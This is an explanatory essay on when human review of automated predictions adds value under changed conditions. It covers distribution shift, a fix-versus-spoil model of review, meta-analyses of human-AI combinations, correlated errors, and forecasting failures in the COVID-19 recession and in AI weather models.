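# Does human oversight of AI add most value when conditions change?

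## The claim and the terms it uses

A common view is that an automated system can run more or less alone while conditions stay the same, and that human oversight adds most value when they change. The usual example is a forecasting model in a pandemic. Suppose an airline predicts its monthly passenger numbers with a model trained on ten years of monthly data. The model captures yearly growth and the summer peak, and for a long time its forecasts are good enough for planning crews and fuel. Then, in March 2020, governments close their borders. The model still forecasts an ordinary April, because its data contain only ordinary Aprils, while anyone following the news knows that the planes will be nearly empty.

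Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar (2024), in *Forecasting interrupted time series*, trace the difficulty to the assumption in most models of this kind that the data will keep evolving much as before. An event as big as COVID-19 can make that assumption false, at least for a while. People who hold the common view generalise from the newspaper reader to human overseers of all sorts of systems. How far that generalisation holds depends on what "human oversight" and "conditions change" mean, and people use both phrases for several quite different things.

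### Human oversight

Human oversight means people monitoring an automated system's outputs or actions, with the power to correct, override or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also defines oversight as monitoring and intervening, but adds that it must be deliberate, meaning that someone has the job, is trained for it, and has a position in an organisation that lets them do it.

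Oversight usually takes one of three forms, for which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard labels. With a human *in the loop*, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and steps in on exceptions. With a human *over the loop*, people set the objectives and review the results in aggregate, perhaps once a month. (The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) speak of a "human-in-command" where this list has "over the loop".)

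The form of oversight determines what a person can notice. Gaube and colleagues use the example of a hospital tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who checks the tool's output for each patient can catch individual mistakes, but has little chance of noticing that the tool's hit rate has fallen by two points since the spring. A clinical safety officer who tracks its performance over thousands of scans can notice that decline, but doesn't see individual patients. So "more oversight when conditions change" might mean more sign-offs, closer monitoring, or a meeting to retrain the model, and an argument for one of these doesn't necessarily support the others.

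### What it is that changes

A predictive model turns inputs, x, into a prediction about an outcome, y. The data behind it have a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

The factor P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each outcome is, given the input. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the joint distribution in the data used to build the model and the joint distribution in the data it is used on. Medical researchers call this dataset shift.

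An example from *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) can illustrate most of the terms used here. A model predicts electricity demand from past usage times, temperature and humidity, but fails as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads.

If summers get hotter, 38-degree days become more common than they were in the model's training data, but households use as much power on those days as they always did. This is *covariate shift*, in which P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. It also occurs when an image classifier trained on dogs on grass is shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, since the right label is still "dog". A model may still do badly under covariate shift because it had few training examples like the inputs it now receives.

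Rooftop solar panels change how demand on the grid depends on the weather. A sunny noon at 30 degrees used to mean heavy demand and now means light demand. This is *concept shift*, a change in P(y | x), because the same inputs now go with a different outcome. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives an example from journalism, in which the same articles divide differently into "local news" and "world news" depending on where the newspaper is. Definitions vary. That paper reserves the term for cases where the distribution of inputs, P(x), stays the same, whereas Tamang and colleagues allow P(x) and P(y | x) to change together. Their convention is more useful here, since a pandemic changes who travels as well as what a given traveller does.

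A *regime change* is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, so that relations learned before it no longer hold. The solar panels are an example, because they will stay in place. A change in record-keeping can be another. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, studied records from a Boston hospital in which the diagnosis codes switch from one edition of the international classification of diseases, with about 13,000 codes, to the next, with about 68,000. The switch changed only how illnesses were recorded, but for a model that takes the codes as inputs, that can be as serious as a change in the illnesses themselves.

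A *turning point* is the moment a series reverses direction, such as the start of a recession or the peak of an epidemic wave. In the electricity case, it might be the year demand starts to fall after a long rise.

The two remaining terms concern single cases. An *out-of-distribution case* is one unlike those in the training data, such as the day of a total solar eclipse or, in an example from Tamang and colleagues, a fox shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. A *broken-leg cue* is a rare, decisive fact about one case that a person can see and the model does not take as input. De Baets (2016) gives the example behind the name in *Allowing for promotion effects in forecasting*. A 90% probability that someone will go to the cinema is no longer reliable once you learn that they have just broken a leg. For the electricity model, a broken-leg cue might be a fire that shut the city's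 largest factory this morning.

The difference between these last two is easy to miss but matters a lot for oversight. If sunlight is one of the model's inputs, the eclipse shows up there, so software that compares new inputs with old ones may detect it. The factory fire leaves the hour, temperature and humidity looking ordinary, so no check on the inputs will detect it.

### How the claim changes with the term

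A broken leg can happen in an entirely stable world. Write z for the fact that the model does not take as input. What the model learns is an average over that fact:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z | x), summing over the values of z

If one cinema-goer in a thousand has a broken leg, the model's 90% figure already accounts for them. Every year, the model is right about the group as a whole but wrong about the person with the broken leg. Someone who can spot broken legs is therefore useful at a low and steady rate, so the claim that people add most when conditions change is false for this kind of usefulness.

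With the same formula, broken legs can also cause a concept shift if they become common. Suppose an icy winter leaves one person in ten with a broken leg, none of whom go out, while everyone else behaves as before. The overall rate falls from 90% to about 81%. Broken legs affect cinema-going just as they did before, but the model has no input for them, so the relation between its inputs and the outcome has changed. Many shifts probably happen this way, when a factor outside the model becomes common. This is one reason people move so easily from talking about human insight into single cases to talking about human insight into changing conditions.

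Turning points cause the opposite confusion, because they sound like change but many belong to a known cycle. Electricity demand starts to fall every night, and a model with the hour among its inputs predicts the turn without help. Some models can even represent a switch between regimes; Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar mention a family of models with several regimes built in. Recessions are a harder case because they recur at irregular intervals. Whether a turning point counts as a change of conditions therefore depends on what the model already contains, so a bend in a chart is not enough to identify one.

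Long experience also helps a person more under covariate shift than under concept shift. Under covariate shift the old relation still holds, so an engineer who remembers one very hot summer may know what the model has too little data to learn. When concept shift replaces that relation, the engineer's experience and the model's data are both out of date, and the engineer needs fresh information about the new conditions.

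### Events from outside

Forecasters divide the subject by the outside events that disturb a time series. In *Incorporating external factors into time series forecasts*, De Baets and Harvey (2023) classify these events by the properties of the event itself and the characteristics of its impact. One question from each category matters most for the claim about oversight, namely whether anyone foresaw the event and whether its effect lasts.

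| | Temporary effect | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen | A supermarket's two-week promotion | A hospital's scheduled switch to new diagnosis codes |
| Not foreseen | A power cut that halts a factory | A pandemic after which many commuters go on working from home |

"Foreseen" can refer to an event's cause or to its timing. *EMBERS at 4 years* (2016), an account of a system that forecasts civil unrest, separates uncertainty about the two. It classes events with known timing as planned or recurring, and the rest as spontaneous or "black swans". For example, people may know for months that a union is angry without knowing which week it will strike.

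Forecasters often can't know whether an effect will last when it matters most, because persistence takes time to observe. The distinction between temporary and lasting effects is familiar. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes an earlier scheme that separated transient factors from changes of trend, and *AION* (2026), a design for AI systems that analyse time series, includes a check on whether an effect persists beyond a local shock or alters the regime. If a disturbance is temporary, the older data are still the best guide and a forecaster should set the unusual months aside, but if it is lasting, the forecaster should rely on those months instead. In May 2020 the airline's planners had to choose between these responses without knowing whether the change would last.

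The claim about oversight seems to apply most naturally to events that nobody foresaw and whose effects last. When people foresee an event, it is usually easier to give the model the information as an input. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar describe models with an extra input that marks the period of an interruption, and a sales model can take a promotion calendar in the same way. The planner who knew about the promotion then no longer has any information that the model lacks.

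### The argument in steps

People seldom write the case for the common view out in full. It seems to run as follows.

1. A model's errors grow when conditions change.
2. At such times people have information or flexibility that the model lacks.
3. They notice the change in time for it to matter.
4. They can act on it well, by correcting, overriding or stopping the model.
5. So human review adds most value when conditions change.
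6. So oversight effort should be concentrated there.

The airline's empty April illustrates premise 1. Premise 2 is the one advocates tend to state outright. *Allowing for promotion effects in forecasting* contrasts models, which miss unexpected changes, with experts, who can identify new variables. *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* (2024) gives the economists' version, in which models capture long-term tendencies while people can observe a recent shock and judge its effect. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a research tradition in which judgment complements a model when outcomes depend on facts outside the data series, such as promotions or a competitor's moves.

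There are two reasons to be cautious about that last formulation. Promotions and competitors are part of ordinary business, so the advantage it describes is not confined to times of change. The system in that work also uses an AI agent built on a language model to revise the forecast, and this agent can use written context that a statistical model cannot. The advantage people get from extra information therefore depends on which model they are compared with, and it can disappear even if conditions don't become more stable.

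Premises 3 and 4 get less attention than they deserve. For Gaube and colleagues, the capacity to intervene depends on both the understanding to recognise that action is necessary and the control to carry it out. A planner who works out in June that April was going to be bad is too late to act. Working it out in March doesn't help if the planner has no authority to cancel a fuel contract. The premises also have to hold on the same occasion and for the same people, which they don't if head office has the information and the night shift has the override button.

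Even if all four are true, step 5 does not quite follow, because the word "most" compares unstable periods with stable ones, and supporting it requires evidence about both. The value of review is the outcome with it minus the outcome of the model alone. A larger model error allows a larger gain without guaranteeing one. If review cuts the average error from 10 to 7 in stable periods and from 30 to 28 in a crisis, the model's error is three times as large in the crisis and people still reduce it, but review adds more value in the stable periods, when it cuts the error by 3 rather than 2.

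Step 6 is a separate claim about how to spend a budget, and a person could accept step 5 but reject it. Someone has to be watching during a stable period to know when it has ended. If oversight needs designated people with training and authority, as Gaube and colleagues maintain, then much of the effort that helps in a crisis has to come before it. Stable periods also contain far more decisions, and a small gain on each of a million can add up to more than a large gain on each of a thousand. More review also may not be the best response to a change. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* mentions that a widely used hospital alert for sepsis went out of service during the pandemic, and reviewers have nothing to check when an alert is off.

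## How to measure what human review adds

A reviewer can raise accuracy by correcting a model's mistake or lower it by replacing a correct output with a wrong one. Accounts of oversight tend to feature the corrections, because caught errors are memorable and errors that reviewers introduce often go unnoticed. A fair comparison of stable and changed conditions has to count both.

### Errors fixed and outputs spoiled

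Suppose that every output is either right or wrong and that all errors are equally costly. The value of review then depends on three rates:

- e, the model's error rate
- f, the share of the model's errors that the reviewer fixes
- h, the share of the model's correct outputs that the reviewer spoils

The model is wrong in a share e of cases, and the reviewer fixes a fraction f of those, which gains e·f correct outcomes per case. The model is right in the other 1 − e, and the reviewer spoils a fraction h of those. So

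value added per case = e·f − (1 − e)·h

Suppose a model errs at rate e, and a reviewer fixes a wrong output with probability f and spoils a correct one with probability h. Review helps when e·f > (1 − e)·h, or equivalently when f/h > (1 − e)/e. This threshold is higher for more accurate models because the reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil. If the model errs 5% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to fix a wrong output as to spoil a correct one. If it errs 40% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 1.5 times as likely.

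The formula can also be written as e·(f + h) − h. If f and h stay fixed, value added rises linearly with the model's error rate. So if reviewers perform as well in a crisis as in an ordinary month, and the model performs worse, review adds more per case in the crisis. The common view is right about value per case under these assumptions, so most of the dispute is about whether f and h stay fixed.

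Errors usually differ in cost. If fixing an error saves an amount a, spoiling a correct output costs an amount b, and the reviewer's time costs k per case, then

value added per case = e·f·a − (1 − e)·h·b − k

Suppose a tool that reads scans errs 5% of the time, and a radiologist fixes 30% of its errors but spoils 2% of its correct readings. Per 1,000 scans, that is 15 readings fixed and 19 spoiled. If a fixed error and a spoiled reading matter equally, the radiologist does slight net harm. If the fixed errors are mostly missed tumours and the spoiled readings mostly lead to an unnecessary second scan, the review is well worth having. Ignoring the radiologist's time, review is worthwhile when the benefit of fixing an error is more than about 1.27 times the harm of spoiling a correct reading.

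### Value per case, in total and per hour

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 cases, 200 fall in changed conditions. The model is wrong on 5% of the stable cases and 40% of the changed ones. The table shows two possible reviewers for each condition, with all errors weighted equally.

| Cases | f | h | Fixed per 1,000 | Spoiled per 1,000 | Net per 1,000 | Net over all such cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
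| 9,800 stable | 30% | 2% | 15 | 19 | −4 | −39 |
| 9,800 stable | 30% | 0.5% | 15 | 5 | +10 | +100 |
| 200 changed | 30% | 2% | 120 | 12 | +108 | +22 |
| 200 changed | 20% | 25% | 80 | 150 | −70 | −14 |

With f at 30% and h at 2% throughout, the common view looks right. Review loses 4 correct outcomes per 1,000 stable cases and gains 108 per 1,000 changed ones. Reviewing all 10,000 cases would still produce about 18 fewer correct outcomes than reviewing none, because 9,800 of the cases are stable.

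If the reviewer spoils 0.5% of correct outputs in stable cases instead of 2%, review yields about 100 net corrections across the stable cases and about 22 across the changed ones. A changed case still gains about ten times as much from review as a stable one. Whether review adds most when conditions change therefore depends on whether value is measured per case or in total.

A third measure is value per hour, which depends on how long each review takes. At one minute per case, an hour of review yields about 6.5 more correct outcomes among changed cases and 0.6 more among stable ones. But changed cases often take longer because the reviewer may have to call people or look for fresh data. At fifteen minutes each, an hour on changed cases yields only about 0.4 more correct outcomes, less than the 0.6 from stable cases at one minute each. These figures also assume that the reviewer can tell which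 cases are changed, which in practice requires some kind of warning, and warnings are imperfect.

In the last row of the table, the reviewer gets worse along with the model. A reviewer who hears that conditions have changed may start overriding the model freely, relying on experience that is also out of date. If f falls to 20% and h rises to 25%, review causes a net loss of 70 correct outcomes per 1,000 changed cases, even though the model is wrong in 40% of them.

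### What experiments have found

To measure value added, an experimenter has to score the model alone as well as the person and the model together. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compiled the largest collection of such experiments on the earlier generation of AI systems. They preregistered their method, screened 5,126 papers from January 2020 to June 2023, and kept the 74 that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two combined. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 effects. In over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to oversight with a human in the loop.

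They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower). On average, then, an organisation would have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

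For oversight, the average matters less than whether the person or the AI was better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves or the AI.

Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues illustrate this. They used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same 73% accuracy on different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. In classifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The AI's error rate, e, was 27% on both tasks, but the value added over the AI alone was −4 points for hotel reviews and +17 points for birds. To gain 17 points, participants must have fixed at least 63%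 of the AI's errors. Because e was the same, the difference between the two tasks comes entirely from f and h.

This gives the common view some conditional support. If a change in conditions makes a model less accurate than reviewers it used to outperform, adding human review should go from lowering accuracy to raising it. But the meta-analysis compares different tasks, and none of its studies followed the same reviewers through a change. A change can also make the reviewers worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, cites a more direct test from 2021, in which Liu and colleagues gave human-AI teams out-of-distribution examples in three difficult tasks. The teams did no better than the AI alone.

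Most of these experiments measure plain accuracy, which counts all errors equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions a few rare errors can be extremely harmful, so it may be worth including people even if they lower average accuracy, provided they catch enough of those errors.

The finding may also be specific to its period. As *Confirmation bias* notes, the overall loss disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023, which show no clear effect in either direction. But the loss reappears in newer work. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better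 of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Without the experiments they flagged as outliers, the shortfall was 0.20.

Only 171 of those 1,955 effects, about one in eleven, come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can be evidence that AI helps people, but an organisation that cites them in support of human oversight is using the wrong baseline, because they don't include a comparison with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they treat that comparison as exploratory because the experiments differed in many other ways.

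One objection to all these averages is that participants had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers from the first meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, the human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g of 0.12). In the others they did slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger where the AI also explained its outputs, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

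No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so something else about these studies may explain the pattern. If feedback is the cause, experienced reviewers in a stable job are probably better than the meta-analyses suggest, because they have had years to learn where the model goes wrong. A change in conditions would then reduce that advantage, because reviewers learned when to trust the model under the old conditions and feedback about the new ones arrives late. Berger and colleagues name delayed and noisy feedback as obstacles to learning.

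People and models can also be combined in ways other than review. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes simulations on more than 2,100 short case descriptions, in which collectives of medical professionals and AI models gave the most accurate diagnoses. Berger and colleagues regard gains as well documented when a statistical rule merges independent judgments. These gains are not evidence for review when the reviewer sees the model's answer first, because that reviewer does not judge independently. But they do show that people have useful information that review may waste.

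### When people and models make the same mistakes

The rate f is the chance that the reviewer gets a case right given that the model got it wrong. It can be low even for a very good reviewer if the cases the model gets wrong are also hard for the reviewer.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out how much this matters. A person wants to estimate a quantity θ, such as next month's demand. The person has one noisy signal of it and the AI has another:

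s_H = λ_H·θ + ε_H

s_A = λ_A·θ + ε_A

The errors ε_H and ε_A are jointly normal and may be correlated. The person can base the estimate on s_H alone or also give some weight to s_A, and the penalty is the squared error. If the person knew exactly how the AI's signal related to the truth, any new information in it would help. Byun and Wilder assume the person doesn't know this exactly, and ask when using the AI's signal is still guaranteed to help.

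Scale s_H so that it is already the person's best estimate of θ. Let n be the share of its variance that is noise, δ the smallest covariance between the AI's signal and the truth that the person considers possible, and γ the largest covariance between the two errors. Some positive weight on the AI's signal guarantees an improvement if and only if

γ < δ·n

and the largest guaranteed reduction in expected squared error is (δ·n − γ)² / Var(s_A). For example, let δ be 0.5, n be 0.4 and the variance of the AI's signal be 1. With uncorrelated errors the guaranteed reduction is 0.04. With an error covariance of 0.1 it falls to 0.01, and at 0.2 it is zero. Because of the square, even a moderate overlap in errors removes most of the gain.

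The baseline here is the person alone, but for oversight it is the model alone. The algebra is symmetrical, so we can swap the two signals. Then n is the share of noise in the model's signal, and δ describes how well the person's judgment tracks the truth. A change of conditions has two opposing effects. It makes the model noisier, which raises n and makes a gain from the person easier to guarantee. But if it surprises both the person and the model, γ rises, and nobody can be sure that the person's judgment still tracks the truth, which lowers δ.

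Byun and Wilder then compared the errors of people and language models on real forecasts. On 181 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, the errors of human experts and OpenAI's GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.963. In predicting the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation between the errors of people and the smaller GPT-5-mini was 0.216. They also tried prompts meant to make the model err differently from people, but only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative.

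The correlation of 0.963 probably overstates how similarly people and models reason. When an event surprises everyone, all the forecasts miss in the same direction, whatever reasoning produced them. The raw squared errors behind the figure are also oddly large, at about 0.5 for both people and models, when answering 50% to every yes/no question would give 0.25. The way the researchers scaled the forecasts or matched them to outcomes may therefore have raised the correlation. The lower figure of 0.216 doesn't have this problem and is still positive.

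A way of combining human and model forecasts that works well in one set of conditions can work poorly in another. In a further test in the same work, Byun and Wilder fitted a formula for weighting the two kinds of forecast on all topics but one, then applied it to the remaining topic. Sometimes the error was no higher than that of a formula fitted to the topic itself, but for experiments on attitudes to immigration, the squared error was about six times as high.

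*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) traces the errors a person and an AI share to the information they share. In its model, each sees some of a large pool of cues, which are noisy hints about the truth. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has. The paper illustrates the value of low overlap with a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them, on its own, means a 6.5% chance of disease. If they rely on separate evidence and both flag a patient, the chance is 83.1%.

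Someone who knew the overlap could discount for it, and would then never do worse for having the extra signal. Amin and colleagues assume instead that people treat the AI's view as independent of their own, so that they count shared evidence twice, a mistake known as correlation neglect. Write τ_H and τ_A for the precision of the person's and the AI's information (one divided by the variance of its error) and τ_0 for the precision of what everyone knew beforehand. The expected squared error of the person with the AI is then

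1/T + 2λ·τ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

and that of the AI alone is 1/(τ_0 + τ_A). The second term in the first expression is the price of overlap. Comparing the two expressions shows when the person's involvement helps. With τ_0 and τ_H both equal to 1 and an overlap of 10%, the person improves on the AI until the AI is about 5.7 times as precise as the person. At an overlap of 45% the limit falls to about 1.5 times, and at 67% to about 1.1 times.

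Under this model, a change of conditions favours review if it brings the person news that the AI can't get, which lowers the overlap, and if it makes the AI less precise. Both are true for the airline planner who reads about closed borders. But the model assumes that every cue is right on average, so more cues always help. After a regime change, cues from the old conditions can all be wrong in the same direction. A planner and an AI that both learned from the previous twenty years may then make the same mistake, even if they share no cues.

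### Choosing the crises afterwards

The 200 changed cases in the worked example are labeled as changed. Researchers can label cases this way because they study a pandemic or a recession after it has happened, but a reviewer working at the time doesn't have those labels.

People often notice a crisis because the forecasts failed, and this affects what the studies measure. Suppose that a model and a human forecaster are equally accurate overall, and that their errors are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. If a researcher selects the months in which the model was 10 points too high, the forecaster will have been only 5 points too high on average. The forecaster seems to have coped better with the crisis only because the months were selected by the model's errors. If the researcher instead selected months in which the forecaster was 10 points too high, the model would look better by the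 same amount.

Selecting by outcome also rewards people who always expect the worst. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and noise. It compared a forecaster who knows the predictable part exactly, one who always forecasts the long-run average of zero, and an "extremist" who knows the predictable part and adds 2.5 to it.

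| Forecast | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Predictable part plus 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all outcomes but the best when only the highest 5% are counted, beating even a forecaster who makes the best possible use of the same information. Lerch and colleagues link this to the praise economists received after 2008 for predicting the financial crisis. The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict.

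Reviewers can benefit in the same way. A reviewer who suspects a crisis everywhere might fix 60% of the model's errors but spoil 10% of its correct outputs. In the 200 changed cases of the worked example, this reviewer gains 180 correct outcomes per 1,000, against 108 for the reviewer who fixes 30% and spoils 2%. The more suspicious reviewer would therefore look better in a study confined to the crisis. But over all 10,000 cases, that reviewer reduces correct outcomes by about 600, compared with about 18 for the other.

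The remedy is to group cases by something known before the outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends taking all the occasions on which a forecaster made a given prediction and averaging the outcomes. The equivalent for oversight is to compare reviewers' decisions with the model's across every period in which reviewers suspected a change, including those in which nothing had changed. For probability forecasts, Lerch and colleagues describe scoring rules that give extra weight to extreme outcomes without rewarding exaggeration. In their simulation, the honest forecaster again ranked first under these rules. They see no obvious equivalent for single-number forecasts.

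An organisation can estimate e, f and h if it stores the model's original output, the reviewer's decision and the eventual outcome for every case, including the uneventful ones. Some outcomes will remain unknown. For example, when a reviewer refuses a loan that the model would have approved, nobody finds out whether the borrower would have repaid, so the refusal can't be classified as a fix or a spoiled output.

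## Why models fail when conditions change, and when they adapt

A model's errors usually grow when conditions change, as the common view assumes. In the notation of the previous section, e rises. How much it rises, and for how long, depends on the model and on the change. Some models recover within a month or two without anyone reviewing their output.

### What fitting a model does

To fit a model, a program searches for the function g that makes the average error on past data as small as possible. With squared errors, it minimises

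(1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − g(xᵢ))²

over the n past cases. Nothing in this expression refers to the future, so the fitted function is only as good as the resemblance between future cases and past ones.

Rare cases have little influence on a model's average error. Suppose its squared error is 1 on 99% of past cases and 9 on the unusual 1%. The average is 1.08, and even perfect predictions for the unusual cases would lower it by only 0.09. If a covariate shift then makes half of all cases unusual, the average error rises to 5, although neither the model nor the relation it learned has changed.

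The search also uses any relation that helped in the past data, whether or not it has a lasting cause. For example, an image classifier can lower its error by treating green grass as evidence of a dog, but this stops working when dogs are photographed indoors.

Some models also cannot predict anything larger than what they were fitted to. Take four past days:

| Temperature (degrees) | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
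|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

A linear model fits these exactly with demand = 10 + 2 × temperature, so it predicts 90 for a 40-degree day. A decision tree sorts days into groups using yes/no questions and predicts the average demand of the past days in the same group. If the only question is whether the temperature is above 27.5 degrees, the groups average 55 and 75, and the tree predicts 75 for a 40-degree day. A second question could separate the 35-degree day from the 30-degree day and raise the prediction to 80. No question can raise it further, because an average of past demands cannot exceed the largest of them. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, so it cannot predict more than 80 either.

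The ceiling is sometimes correct. If every air conditioner in the city is already running at 35 degrees, demand at 40 will stay near 80 and the linear model's prediction will be 10 too high. The four days of data fit a plateau and a continued rise equally well.

### Forecasting the COVID-19 recession

The pandemic tested both kinds of model on real economic data. In *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021) assembled 112 monthly indicators of the UK economy and forecast 12 of them up to three months ahead, from January 2008 to the autumn of 2020. Each month, they re-estimated every model on all the data so far. Their benchmark was an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own recent values.

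Hours worked fell more in the spring of 2020 than they ever had in the data. In one-month-ahead forecasts for 2011–2020, only *macroeconomic random forests* beat the benchmark, with mean squared errors 0.69 to 0.78 times as large. These models fit a small linear equation to each group of observations in a tree, where ordinary forests take an average, so they can predict values outside the historical range. The other nonlinear methods, including ordinary forests, had errors 1.05 to roughly 1.5 times the benchmark's, and linear models with many inputs generally did worse still. A neural network, which can also extrapolate in principle, was slightly more accurate than the macroeconomic forests before the pandemic but largely missed the fall in hours.

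The same tables show that extrapolation can increase forecast errors. Three months ahead, the macroeconomic forests' squared errors on hours worked were 1.4 to 4.7 times the benchmark's. Boosted trees, whose predictions level off outside the range of their data, had slightly smaller errors than the benchmark. Extrapolation also made employment forecasts worse. Government support kept most people in their jobs, but linear models predicted a collapse. Apart from the benchmark, the most accurate linear forecast of employment in 2020 was one of no change.

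Most models predicted that housing costs would fall in 2020 because their training data contained only one earlier recession, that of 2008–09, when house prices fell along with economic activity. The squared errors of linear models with many inputs rose to well over ten times the benchmark's. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues point out that an economist had information that the algorithms lacked, suggesting that the link between house prices and economic activity was peculiar to 2008–09. The models that beat the benchmark relied mainly on recent values of the series they were forecasting.

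The researchers identified the suitable models only afterwards, from a few months of data. For each of the four indicators they examined closely, the best model before the pandemic was different from the best one during it, so a forecaster choosing by track record in February 2020 would have picked the wrong model for all four.

### Storms stronger than any in the data

A recession changes many things at once, so it's hard to know which change made a model fail. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a single gap in an AI model's training data. The model, FourCastNet, predicts global weather six hours ahead, then uses each prediction as input to forecast further. From its training data for 1979–2015, they removed every sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics.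 Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so the removed samples, a quarter of the data, included roughly all cyclones of categories 3 to 5. A control version lost as many samples at random but kept the strong storms. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023.

The control did about as well as a model trained on everything, so training on less data did no harm. When the version trained without strong storms started its forecast from a weak cyclone, the predicted storm intensified normally for about a day, then almost stopped near 988 hectopascals and barely got below 980. The real storms went below 970. When the forecast started after the cyclone had passed 988, the predicted storm weakened towards the range in the training data. This version predicted storm tracks, weaker cyclones and ordinary global weather as well as the others did,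 so a standard accuracy test would have missed the problem. Nothing in its forecasts of a moderate storm showed that they were unreliable.

The model forecast category 5 cyclones in the Western Pacific much better when strong storms were missing only from that region's training data, and for 3 of the 13 it matched the model trained on everything. It had evidently learned from strong cyclones in other oceans. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure had been in the training data all along and hadn't helped, probably because different physics drives them. A later paper, *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), supports this reading. It examines the storm that flooded Dubai in 2024, which GraphCast, another AI weather model, forecast eight days ahead. The paper attributes this success to similar storms elsewhere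 in GraphCast's training data and reports no evidence that the model extrapolated from weaker ones.

So an event can be unprecedented for a city and familiar to a model trained on the whole planet. This helps with a dispute that ran through 2026 over how well AI models forecast record-breaking weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the leading European physics model beat AI models on record heat, cold and wind. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then used several scoring methods to compare three AI models with the physics model on the same forecasts. The physics model tended to score better when only the occasions on which a record fell were counted. This is the same selection by outcome that rewarded the "extremist" in the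 previous section. The AI models generally did better under scores that also penalised false alarms. Their errors were mostly missed records, while the physics model's were mostly false alarms.

Newer AI models, which produce a range of possible forecasts instead of one, do better still. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examined heat records over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every forecast from the physics model, compared with 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. The results for cyclones are more mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model, under its research name FGN, forecast the storm's position better than the physics model for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but still underestimated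 peak winds. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an older AI model, predicted cyclone tracks better than physics models overall but did worse on the rare tracks that turn suddenly.

None of this work repeats the removal experiment, so it does not refute it. The 2026 results do suggest that a broadly trained model seldom encounters a gap in its training data like the one that made FourCastNet fail. For example, a record July high in London would be ordinary in Baghdad, and a global model has data from both. There is still no good reason to expect such a model to forecast well when it does encounter a gap.

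### Repairs that need little judgment

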